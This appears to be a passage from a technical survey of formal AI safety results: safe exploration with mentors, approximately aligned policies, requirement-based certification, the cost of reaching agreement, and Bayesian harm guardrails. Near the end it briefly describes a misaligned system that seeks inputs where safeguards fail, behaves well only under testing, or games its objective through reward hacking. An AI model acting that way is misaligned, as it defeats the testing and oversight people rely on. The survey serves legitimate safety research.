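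These results have limited practical importance, because the languages that computer programs can recognise form a single countable collection, and the collections in question must also include languages that no program can recognise. A low rate of mistakes can also be misleading, since a learner may repeat one valid string many times and only occasionally output a new invalid one. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that the differences between rates remain when the learner is not allowed to repeat strings.

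A limit on the long-run share of mistakes allows any number of early mistakes. Li and colleagues ask for a guarantee over a fixed number of steps T that holds for every possible K and every order of examples. They call generation no-regret if the largest possible number of mistakes grows more slowly than T. Some countable collections fail this test. Suppose K contains all strings except some unknown finite set. That set might contain everything a learner outputs in its first T steps, so all T outputs can be mistakes. This is consistent with the bound of Kleinberg and colleagues because such a K may be very far down the list. Their algorithm can make 100 mistakes only on a language that comes after about the first nine billion.

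No-regret generation is possible if the collection has a finite Littlestone dimension d. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts whether each string is in K and is then told the answer. The generator then makes at most a constant times d log(1 + T/d) mistakes. For some collections, no generator can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

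Li and colleagues also cover the case where the examples contain errors, so there may not be a candidate language that contains them all. For each candidate, they count the outputs that fall outside it and subtract the number of examples that do. If d is finite, a learner can keep this difference below a constant times √(dT log(1 + T/d)) for every candidate at once. This guarantee limits false statements only relative to those in the examples. If a fifth of the examples are false, a learner can meet the guarantee while making false statements a fifth of the time.

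## Avoiding irreversible mistakes by asking for help

Most guarantees for agents that learn by acting assume that the agent can make up for any mistake later. That holds for a program that outputs an invalid string and can do better with the next one, but a surgical robot that cuts an artery may not get another chance. Without that assumption, trial and error alone can't guarantee good results, but an agent that can ask a mentor what to do may still learn safely.

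### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of the problem. An agent has two actions, a and b. In one environment, a earns a reward of 1 every round, while b leads to a trap, a state where all later rewards are 0. In another environment, the two actions are swapped. Suppose the agent doesn't know which environment it is in and takes b first with probability p. Over T rounds, its regret (its shortfall against the best policy) is at least about pT in the first environment and (1 − p)T in the second. One of these is at least T/2, so no agent can keep its regret low in both. The first action reveals which environment the agent is in, but by then it may already be in the trap.

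Researchers usually exclude traps by assumption. Some assume that the agent returns to its starting point at regular intervals, and others that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious method is to judge each decision only from the state the agent has already reached. An agent in a trap then counts as performing perfectly, because it can do nothing better from there. Kosoy notes that algorithms with this kind of guarantee across enough environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

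### Exploring until destroyed

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a similar result for a very general class of agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. At each step the agent acts and receives a reward between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. The environment can be anything whose probabilities a program can compute. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward tends to the best achievable from its current position.

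This standard is lenient, since even an agent in a trap can meet it. Yet Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent meets it, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated.

The proof shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it keeps passing an unmarked lever but pulls it only finitely often, and that a second environment is identical until the agent pulls the lever once more, then pays the maximum reward forever. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never makes that extra pull. It therefore misses the maximum reward in the second environment, which contradicts its optimality, so it must pull the lever infinitely often. If each pull has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying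 the agent, its chance of surviving 500 pulls is below 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The theorem assumes that the agent's expected future reward in the true environment doesn't approach the maximum of 1, since otherwise the agent could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that all existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption. They also prove a slightly weaker theorem for agents whose shortfall tends to zero only on average.

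"Incapacitated" is a stronger word than the definition justifies. An agent counts as incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible to it, which means that no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which it could destroy itself with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of capacity for this to be true, since even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction. But an agent would also count as incapacitated if its surroundings became steadily safer, so that its greatest possible chance of destroying itself fell towards zero, even though it might still be able to do everything its users wanted.

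An agent can avoid the theorem by giving up the goal of being optimal in every environment. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action either never gives a reward, or gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. An agent that maximises its expected reward starts with a 50% belief that the second action will never give a reward. If it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and trying again is no longer worth the lost reward. The agent stops exploring, so it will never find out if the second action starts to give rewards.

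### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to possible environments and possible mentor policies. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of handing over control tends to zero. Its predictions about its own actions and the mentor's become accurate, and its expected reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn from the same position.

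The test of Mentee used a grid of 100 squares with reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

The phrase "from the same position" makes the guarantee much weaker. If Mentee has fallen into a trap, the mentor could do no better there, so Mentee still meets the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could destroy itself while acting on its own beliefs.

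### Surviving every round

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes survival the objective. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.

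Small risks add up over many rounds. If every round carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 rounds is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. Raising this to 99 per cent requires a risk per round of about one in a million. The risk per round can still be too high even if it tends to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. For example, a risk of 1/√T is 1 per cent per round at 10,000 rounds, and the chance of surviving them all is less than one in 10^43.

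Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's probability of surviving all T rounds minus the agent's. They want both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to tend to zero as T grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

To use those answers in new situations, the agent needs some connection between one input and another. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If the current input is x and the agent copies what the mentor would do for another input x′, the payoff changes by at most

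L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.01, copying the mentor's action adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

### Why occasional questions can fail

Even under this assumption, any agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds has worst-case regret that tends to 1. This means the agent is almost certain not to survive in some cases where the mentor would certainly survive.

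The proof uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and two possible actions. Plaut and colleagues divide the interval into f equal sections. Either action may be the safe one in each section, independently of the other sections. The safe action carries no risk. The risk of the other action is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle, as steeply as local generalisation allows. Because both actions are harmless at the edges, knowing the safe action in one section does not help identify the safe action in the next.

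Suppose L = 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. No wrong action carries a risk above 1 in 20,000, and the average is 1 in 40,000. But the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, where it can only guess. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. If there were fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask about nearly every section. If there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would be so small that the agent would survive with at least about 61 per cent probability.

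### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

The agent in this construction can't learn because the mentor's rule has no pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the standard online model. In that model, the learner receives the right answer every round and no mistake is catastrophic.

One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, the same limit on forced mistakes that makes no-regret language generation possible. The other is a finite VC dimension, combined with inputs that aren't too concentrated in any small region. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of actions. For rules like "operate if the reading is above some threshold", it is 1, because no such rule operates at the lower of two readings but not at the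 higher. The Littlestone dimension of these rules is infinite because an adversary can keep choosing readings ever closer to the threshold, which it can't do when the inputs have to be spread out.

The algorithm for two actions works as follows in each round:

1. It gives every candidate policy a weight and uses the weights to pick one, which proposes an action. The class may be infinite, so the candidates are a finite set that approximates it.
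2. With a small probability, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. It searches its stored inputs for those where the mentor chose the proposed action. If none is close enough to the current input, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much each one adds to the risk. If we ignore constants and logarithms, then with one-dimensional inputs, a million rounds and L = 1, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk. So its regret is about 1 per cent, and it asks for help in about 100,000 rounds, or 10 per cent of them.

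For inputs with n dimensions, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)). With ten dimensions and a million rounds, the same calculation gives a regret of 0.52, and the agent asks for help in 72 per cent of rounds. The agent needs a stored answer near almost any input it might meet, and the number of answers it needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

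### Environments that never reset

In this model, the agent and the mentor face the same inputs, and survival is the only goal. A real agent's choices affect its later inputs, and its users want it to do more than survive. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the agent and the mentor act separately from the same starting state and compares their total rewards over T rounds. If the agent enters a trap in the first round, all the reward it then misses counts against it.

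The 2025 algorithm also asks for help in unfamiliar states. Because the agent never observes payoffs, the survival guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues choose payoff functions that describe how an action changes the chance of reaching particular states. The guarantee then limits how much the agent's states can differ from the mentor's.

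Suppose the guarantee limits the total loss of payoff over T rounds to R. The drift then reduces reward by at most R per round, or TR in total, and choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches reduces it by at most another R. Regret is therefore at most (T + 1)R. With R = 0.001 and 10,000 rounds, the agent loses at most about 10 units of reward out of a possible 10,000. The proof also requires that copying the mentor's action from a nearby state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the next state.

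Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions. Over a million rounds, this means asking a question in about 3 per cent of rounds in one dimension and 53 per cent in ten. Reducing the ten-dimensional rate to 1 per cent would take about 10^44 rounds. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rates are poor in high dimensions and suggest that an initial set of recorded examples could improve them.

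The agent also has to know T in advance, because it uses T to decide how close two states must be. Plaut and colleagues say that standard "doubling tricks", which restart the algorithm with a horizon twice as long each time, remove this requirement. Doubling works for ordinary regret, where later rounds can dilute early losses, but it doesn't make the total risk of catastrophe tend to zero, because the first short periods carry a fixed risk that later caution can't undo. A long first period can make this risk small, but the risk won't shrink further as the agent continues.

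### An advisor who is safe but not skilled

An agent that only matches a safe but poorly performing mentor will also perform poorly. Kosoy's agent can do much better than its advisor. Kosoy requires only that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it takes a long-term optimal action with probability above some fixed ε. An advisor who chooses at random among safe actions can meet both conditions.

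The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. At regular intervals it picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe under all of them and the agent takes it. If not, the agent normally lets the advisor act and updates its beliefs. In the example with actions a and b, one delegation is enough, because the advisor takes whichever action is safe and this shows the agent which environment it is in.

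The agent also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, because otherwise it might keep delegating to avoid very unlikely dangers. But it might discard the true hypothesis, so a small risk of entering a trap remains.

For an agent that plans over roughly H rounds, total regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, the agent delegates only about 32 times when H is a million. However, the regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), which is 1,000 for N = 100 hypotheses. With that factor, the bound would not be useful until H exceeded about 10^12, even if every other factor were 1.

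Kosoy's theorem covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. It doesn't need a measure of distance between states, because the agent can recognise when the same state recurs. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, as in a world where no situation ever recurs exactly, but their agent needs to measure the distance between states and is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor.

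### What the mentor must provide

An agent with zero regret is as safe as its mentor, who may not be very safe. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure per round, both have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. As the number of rounds grows, the mentor's chance of surviving tends to zero, and so does the regret of any agent, however reckless. Plaut and colleagues therefore say that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application without one.

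The mentor must also have time to answer. At one minute each, the 100,000 questions in the one-dimensional example would take about 1,700 hours. The theorems assume that every answer arrives before the agent has to act and that the mentor follows a fixed policy. A tired doctor who gives different answers to the same question would violate the second assumption.

Asking the mentor what they would do may be safer than asking them to approve an action the agent proposes, because the mentor doesn't have to judge whether the action is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor might never take certain dangerous sequences of actions, because they are complex and unfamiliar, but still fail to recognise the danger if asked to approve them.

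The agent must also recognise unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure the distance between inputs perfectly, but detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably remains an open problem. In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, a suitable measure would have to treat these spots as far apart. A measure that treated them as close could lead the agent to act without asking for help, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

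### Abstaining when nobody can answer

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) ask what an agent can achieve without a mentor if it can always abstain for a reward of 0. If it acts, it follows an existing policy and earns at most 1, but its losses have no limit. The policy does well on one fully familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs.

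They prove that an agent can't safely try acting once to see what happens. If the expected distance of an input from the familiar one is infinite, there is a reward function under which any agent that always acts in the first round has infinite expected regret. Caution doesn't help if every input is far from the familiar one. If all T inputs lie at distance T, acting might always earn 1, or each attempt might lose about LT. Only acting can show which is true, so an agent that acts risks a loss of about LT, and one that always abstains may miss a total reward of T.

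The positive result covers inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The agent acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where earlier outcomes don't show that acting is harmful. The region is larger for longer horizons. Average regret per round tends to zero, but the bound again grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The result also requires that abstaining is always safe. This may be true for a program that drafts prescriptions for a doctor to sign, but not for a car in moving traffic.

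## Policies that are approximately aligned with high probability

An agent that learns from a mentor needs someone who already knows how to act well, but there may be no such person for decisions such as setting tax rates. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) instead uses people's preferences to evaluate the agent, and aims for a policy that is probably almost as good for a society as the best possible one. Such policies exist if the agent can predict the effects of its actions accurately enough. Tolerating a small error makes some parts of alignment much easier but helps little with others.

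### Measuring social welfare

In the model of Berdoz and Wattenhofer, each of N people assigns every possible state of society a utility between two fixed limits. Social welfare is a power mean of these utilities, with a parameter q that determines how much the worse-off count. If two people have utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, welfare is 0.5 for q = 1 (the ordinary average) and 0.3 for q = 0 (the geometric mean). As q tends to −∞, welfare approaches 0.1, the utility of the worse-off person. Results from social choice theory imply that every reasonable way of combining utilities takes this form under standard conditions, which include treating everyone alike and ranking one state above another if everyone prefers it.

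At each step the agent chooses one of finitely many actions, and the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected total

w₁ + γw₂ + γ²w₃ + …,

where w₁ is the welfare after the first step, w₂ after the second and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and utilities from 0 to 1, values range from 0 to 10.

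A policy is δ-ε probably approximately aligned if, from any given state, its value is within ε of the highest value any policy could achieve, with probability at least 1 − δ. δ and ε have the same roles as in PAC learning. The agent samples people to consult and simulated futures, and δ bounds the probability that these samples are misleading.

Because value is an expected total, the guarantee allows rare disasters. Suppose the best policy keeps everyone at a utility of 1 forever, for a value of 10. A policy that has a 10 per cent chance of reducing everyone to 0 forever, but otherwise gives the same results, has a value of 9, so it counts as approximately aligned when ε = 1.

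### How accurate the world model must be

The agent can't experiment on a society, so it plans with a world model that estimates the probability of each next state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that, for any finite q, a policy with the required tolerances exists and is computable if the model satisfies

D < ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8R²)

for every state and action. R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible utility. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/p̂) over what really happens, where p is the true probability of an outcome and p̂ the model's. A perfect model has D = 0, and a model that gives probability zero to something that can happen has infinite D.

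With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 1, a tenth of the full range of values, D must be below 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. If an action has a 50 per cent chance of causing a recession, the model's estimate of that chance must be between about 49.975 and 50.025 per cent. The model must be about this accurate for every action in every state, including states that no society has ever been in. Giving more weight to the future makes the condition stricter. At γ = 0.99, with ε still a tenth of the range, the limit on D is 10,000 times lower.

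The guarantee therefore allows a less good policy but still sets a worst-case requirement for the agent's knowledge. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that measuring D exactly requires already knowing the true probabilities, and suggest a cautious estimate instead. They also assume that people's preferences never change and that people can evaluate whole states of society.

### The planning algorithm and its cost

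The proof adapts sparse sampling, a planning method that Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published in 2002. To choose an action, the agent does the following:

1. For each action, it draws K possible next states from the world model and asks a random panel of n people to rate them. The average welfare is the estimated immediate reward.
2. It draws another C possible next states and repeats the whole procedure from each of them, looking one step less far ahead.
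3. It adds the discounted value of the best follow-up action to the immediate reward, and picks the action with the highest total.

The search stops H steps ahead, because discounting makes later welfare nearly irrelevant. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states, just as the sample size for an opinion poll barely depends on the size of the country. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the method "computable" in this sense, and they don't claim that it is efficient.

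The estimates must be much more accurate than ε. If every estimated value is within e of the truth, the agent may lose up to 2e at each step by choosing the wrong action, and these losses can add up to 2e/(1 − γ), or 20e when γ = 0.9.

The required K and C both grow roughly as 1/ε², and H grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. Each of the H levels multiplies the number of simulated states by C times the number of actions, so the total grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε. For the earlier values with two actions, δ = 0.01 and a perfect world model, the theorem requires H = 64, K of about 740 million and C of about 60 billion. A single decision then takes about 10^707 simulated states. Halving ε raises H to 71 and the total to about 10^833.

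Sampling opinions saves little at this level of accuracy. For q = 1, the theorem requires a panel of

n ≥ N / (1 + N/(2K)).

In a country of 50 million people, this comes to about 97 per cent of the population. If only the worst-off person counts, sampling fails, because even a panel of 99 per cent of the population has a 1 per cent chance of missing that person, so the theorem excludes infinite values of q.

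The proof requires these amounts, but a better algorithm might need far less. Berdoz and Wattenhofer expect that better algorithms could reduce sampling but would still need a highly accurate world model.

They also show that δ can be zero. The agent's value is already an average over its own random samples, so a small chance of misleading samples lowers it only slightly, and a somewhat larger K brings the loss within ε.

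### Filtering the actions of another policy

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that anyone would use this planner as the main tool for social decisions, and they propose a weaker guarantee for policies that people can't inspect, such as those built on language models. A policy is δ-ω-safe if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action it might take leaves society in a state from which the best possible policy could still achieve an expected value of at least ω. The policy itself can perform badly as long as it keeps a good future possible. Kosoy's advisor, who never takes an action that destroys long-term value, satisfies a similar condition.

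Any policy can be made safe by removing some of its actions. The planner estimates the value of each action, and the filter allows the action only if the estimate is at least

γω + U + α,

where U is the highest possible utility and α is an allowance for errors in the estimate. The value of an action is the welfare at the next step plus γ times the best value achievable afterwards. The next step contributes at most U, so if the true value is at least γω + U, the best value achievable afterwards must be at least ω on average. The policy then chooses among the remaining actions in the same proportions as before. (The printed formula divides their probabilities by the total for the removed actions, when it should be the total for the remaining ones.)

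This theorem holds for a world model of any quality, but an inaccurate model makes α so large that the filter rejects everything. With γ = 0.9, utilities from 0 to 1 and ω = 5, the filter can approve an action only if D is below about 0.001, even when all other errors are zero. At that limit, the model can misjudge a 50 per cent chance by about 2.2 percentage points, roughly 90 times more than before. The filter is still far too slow to run. A search 20 steps deep with K and C both equal to a million could approve the best actions if the model were perfect and everyone voted, but with two actions it would simulate about 10^126 states.

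The definition also permits a policy that repeatedly risks ruin. Suppose one action keeps everyone at a utility of 1, and another has a 90 per cent chance of doing the same and a 10 per cent chance of reducing everyone to 0 forever. After the second action, the best achievable value is 9 on average, so the action passes for ω = 8 if the estimates are accurate enough. A policy that took it 50 times would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of avoiding ruin. Berdoz and Wattenhofer say that if the filter ever blocks every action, society is with high probability not in a destructive state, from which no policy can achieve ω. This doesn't follow from a condition on averages, because the risky action has a 10 per cent chance of leading to such a state.

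A safe policy can also do badly without ever taking a risk. It could keep everyone at the lowest utility forever, as long as at each step a better policy could still have improved matters.

### Generalising from one requirement to another

It is hard to write down a society's welfare function or a formula for what people want from a self-driving car. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) replaces the single formula with many specific requirements. Its framework, Aligned-PAC learning, concerns whether a system that satisfies the requirements used in training also satisfies others it wasn't trained on.

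Each requirement, called a proxy, has a loss function that scores the system's behaviour, a distribution of situations and a threshold for the acceptable average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers in ordinary traffic, and another how often it collides when something appears on the road. The aim is to find a system that is unlikely to violate a requirement drawn from a distribution T. Ordinary PAC learning is the special case with one requirement, where the objective is the average loss itself.

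Under Aligned-PAC, a car that fails the hazard requirement can't make up for it by imitating more closely than the imitation threshold requires. A single average would allow this. On a wide road, a car can follow many slightly different paths, so a model can reduce its average imitation loss by predicting them more exactly. If hazards are rare, this gain can outweigh a much worse response to them.

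Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's most directly useful theorem concerns a system that someone has already trained. An evaluator draws fresh requirements from T, tests the system on fresh situations for each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within every threshold. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and we want to know whether the system exceeds the threshold by more than a margin g on more than a share ε of requirements. It is enough to draw

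(2/ε) · ln(1/δ) requirements and ln 2 / (2g²) situations for each.

With g = 0.05 and ε = δ = 0.01, this means 922 requirements with 139 situations each, or about 128,000 tests. If the system violates a requirement by more than g, testing that requirement detects the violation at least half the time. If more than a fraction ε of requirements are violated this badly, each draw has at least an ε/2 chance of exposing one, so the chance that every test passes is at most δ. The number of tests doesn't depend on the system's size or design.

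They also show how to estimate the gap between performance on the training requirements and performance on T as a whole, measured by the squared excess of the loss over the threshold. A simple method needs on the order of 1/ε³ tests. Checking many requirements roughly and a few closely reduces this to the order of 1/ε², which no method can improve by more than a constant factor. A developer who uses the results to change the system needs fresh tests afterwards.

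A third result gives a training algorithm. It assumes that some system satisfies every requirement with room to spare, and that a learning procedure can find a nearly best system for any weighted average of the requirements. The algorithm trains a system, gives more weight to the requirements that system satisfies worst, and repeats. A system chosen at random from all those trained then satisfies every training requirement on average. With 1,000 requirements, δ = 0.01 and a net margin of 0.1, the stated bound requires about 37,000 rounds, each of which trains a new system. Some of these systems may still violate requirements badly, because the guarantee covers only their average.

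None of this shows that training on some requirements leads to success on others, which is the generalisation the framework is named for. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave the question open and report no experiments. The standard PAC bound for a finite class gives an idea of the difficulty. If we could test each requirement exactly and counted it as one example, a network with a billion 16-bit parameters would need about 1.1 trillion training requirements for ε = 0.01.

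The certificate is also only as good as T. If developers forget requirements about cyclists, the car can pass every test and still be dangerous to cyclists. The tolerated share ε of violated requirements might also include the most important one, unless T gives it a probability above ε. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's guarantee depends on the accuracy of a world model, while this one depends on whether a list of requirements captures what people want, which no theorem in the framework can establish.

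### The cost of reaching agreement

People and AI systems may also have to find out whether they agree about the objectives. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this takes. N agents, some of them human, exchange messages about M objectives until their estimates for each objective are within ε of one another, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, any method requires them to exchange at least on the order of

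M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

This bound is roughly the number of bits needed for every pair of agents to exchange one number per objective, accurate to within ε. Ignoring constants, 1,000 agents with 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.01 need about 6.6 billion bits. Raising ε to 0.1 only halves the bound, whereas reducing the number of objectives to 10 divides it by 100, and reducing the number of agents to 10 divides it by 10,000.

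Making agents faster or more rational doesn't lower this bound, because it counts the information they must exchange. The AAAI conference version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), presents the bound as a limit on alignment itself. However, the bound describes the worst case, in which agents start with unfavourable beliefs, and agents who already agree can stop without exchanging anything.

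The effort needed to reach agreement can also grow with D, the number of possible states of the task. (This D is not the divergence above.) Nayebi shows that this effort no longer depends on D if the agents share a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. A common prior is a strong assumption for a person and a machine that have learned from very different experiences.

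Agents with limited computing power also have to estimate the objectives from samples. Nayebi argues that when the task space is large, these samples miss rare states with high losses, which makes reward hacking "globally inevitable". Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what people want. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety. This approach restricts the task and also tolerates some error.

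Agreement within ε is also weaker than alignment in Berdoz and Wattenhofer's sense. If every engineer and every AI system estimates that a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, they agree perfectly, even if the true chance is 30 per cent. The lower bound therefore applies to the resources needed to reach agreement in hard cases, and using them doesn't ensure that the agents agree on something true.

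### What *The Alignment Trap* proves about small errors

The preprint *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims much more than its proofs support. It presents five "pillars of impossibility" for safe machine learning and holds that these barriers remain even when people tolerate a small error.

The soundest result is that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is computationally hard. Yao turns a logical formula with m yes-or-no variables into a policy that reads m bits and acts safely if they make the formula true, and unsafely otherwise. The policy is therefore perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every combination of values. Deciding this is coNP-complete. A counterexample, once found, quickly shows that the answer is no, but nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

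Yao extends the theorem to error rates below 2^(−m). There are 2^m possible inputs, so a policy that is unsafe on just one of them has an error rate of 2^(−m). A tolerance below that allows no unsafe inputs, so the extended theorem is still about perfect safety.

The preprint nevertheless claims that an error rate of one in a billion, its proposed standard for high-stakes systems, falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. In fact, the region shrinks as m grows, so this error rate falls outside it for any sufficiently complex system. When m is 30 bits or more, 2^(−m) is below one in a billion and the theorem doesn't apply. When m is 29 bits or fewer, the theorem applies, but a computer can test every input, since there are at most about 537 million.

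Tolerating errors makes this checking problem easier in another way. If a policy is unsafe on more than one input in a billion, 4.6 billion random tests will find an unsafe input with about 99 per cent probability. That is a lot of testing, but the number of tests does not depend on m.

A separate theorem is meant to extend impossibility results from zero error to any positive error. According to the theorem, if the perfectly safe policies have zero volume in the space of a system's parameter settings, so do the policies with error at most ε. This implication fails for a system with one parameter between 0 and 1 whose error rate equals that parameter. Only the value 0 is perfectly safe, and a single point has zero length, but the values with an error of at most 1 per cent have length 0.01. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring that the original argument never rely on the error being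 zero, which is what needs to be proved. The proof also treats the policies with error at most ε as a subset of those that meet a stricter limit, but the policies that meet the stricter limit are the subset.

Yao's own simulation shows that approximately safe policies can have positive volume. Of 50,000 random linear policies, 0.372 per cent had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. Picking policies at random would therefore produce one after about 270 attempts on average, and training is usually a better way to search.

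Another theorem states that verifying a policy takes exponential work when cryptography hides the inputs that trigger a catastrophe. In the proof, though, about half of all inputs trigger the catastrophe, so ten random sandbox tests would have about a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, without breaking the cryptography.

Yao replies to the general objection that average cases may be easier than worst cases. A highly capable system with the wrong goals would look for the rare inputs on which safeguards fail, might behave well only during testing, and could change its surroundings so that past tests no longer apply. These are reasons to doubt any guarantee that assumes a fixed distribution, including the estimate of 4.6 billion tests. They concern which guarantee people should demand, but do not strengthen the proofs about small errors.

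## A Bayesian upper bound on the chance of harm

Guarantees that assume a fixed distribution no longer apply when an agent changes its surroundings. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on the probability of harm without this assumption. A guardrail could compute the bound before each action and refuse the action if the bound is too high. The bound holds without knowledge of which theory of the world is true, as long as the true one is among those the guardrail considers.

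Rice's theorem rules out a guardrail that blocks every dangerous program and admits every harmless one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) adds that a finite blacklist can't even block every dangerous program, because infinitely many programs are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues relax both requirements. Their guardrail has a small probability of ever underestimating a risk, and it may refuse any number of harmless actions.

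### Theories as a committee

A theory here assigns a probability to everything the agent might observe, and a probability of harm to every action. The guardrail starts with a possibly infinite list of theories and a prior probability for each. As observations arrive, it multiplies each theory's prior by the probability the theory assigned to those observations, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities.

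Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' forecasts is risky when that member is in the minority. If 100 members are equally plausible, and the one who is right predicts certain harm while the rest predict none, the average forecast is a 1 per cent chance of harm. Acting on the most pessimistic forecast is always safe, but it lets any member block an action, however implausible that member is. The guardrail therefore needs a lower limit on how plausible the true theory could look, so that it can ignore any theory below that limit.

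### How far the truth can fall

Misleading evidence can lower the posterior of the true theory. Suppose a coin is fair, and the guardrail gives prior probability 1/2 to "fair" and 1/2 to "two heads". If the first toss lands heads, the posterior of "fair" falls to 1/3, while tails would raise it to 1.

The proof follows the reciprocal of this posterior, W. It starts at 2 and becomes 3 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is still 2. The same thing happens in general. Let pᵢ be the current posterior of theory i and p\* that of the true theory. After an observation z, the new value of W is

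Σᵢ pᵢPᵢ(z) / (p\*P\*(z)),

where Pᵢ(z) is the probability that theory i gives to z, and P\*(z) is the true probability. To find the average, we multiply by P\*(z) and add up over all z. P\*(z) cancels, each theory's probabilities add up to 1, and the result is 1/p\*, the old value of W. If the true theory rules out some observations that others allow, the average is lower. So W never rises on average.

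Bengio and colleagues then use an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, which they explain with a share price. If a price never rises on average, buying at the start and selling once the price has multiplied by 1/δ cannot make a profit on average. The chance that the price ever rises that much is therefore at most δ. W multiplies by 1/δ when the posterior of the true theory falls to δ times its prior. So with probability at least 1 − δ, that posterior never falls below δ times the prior.

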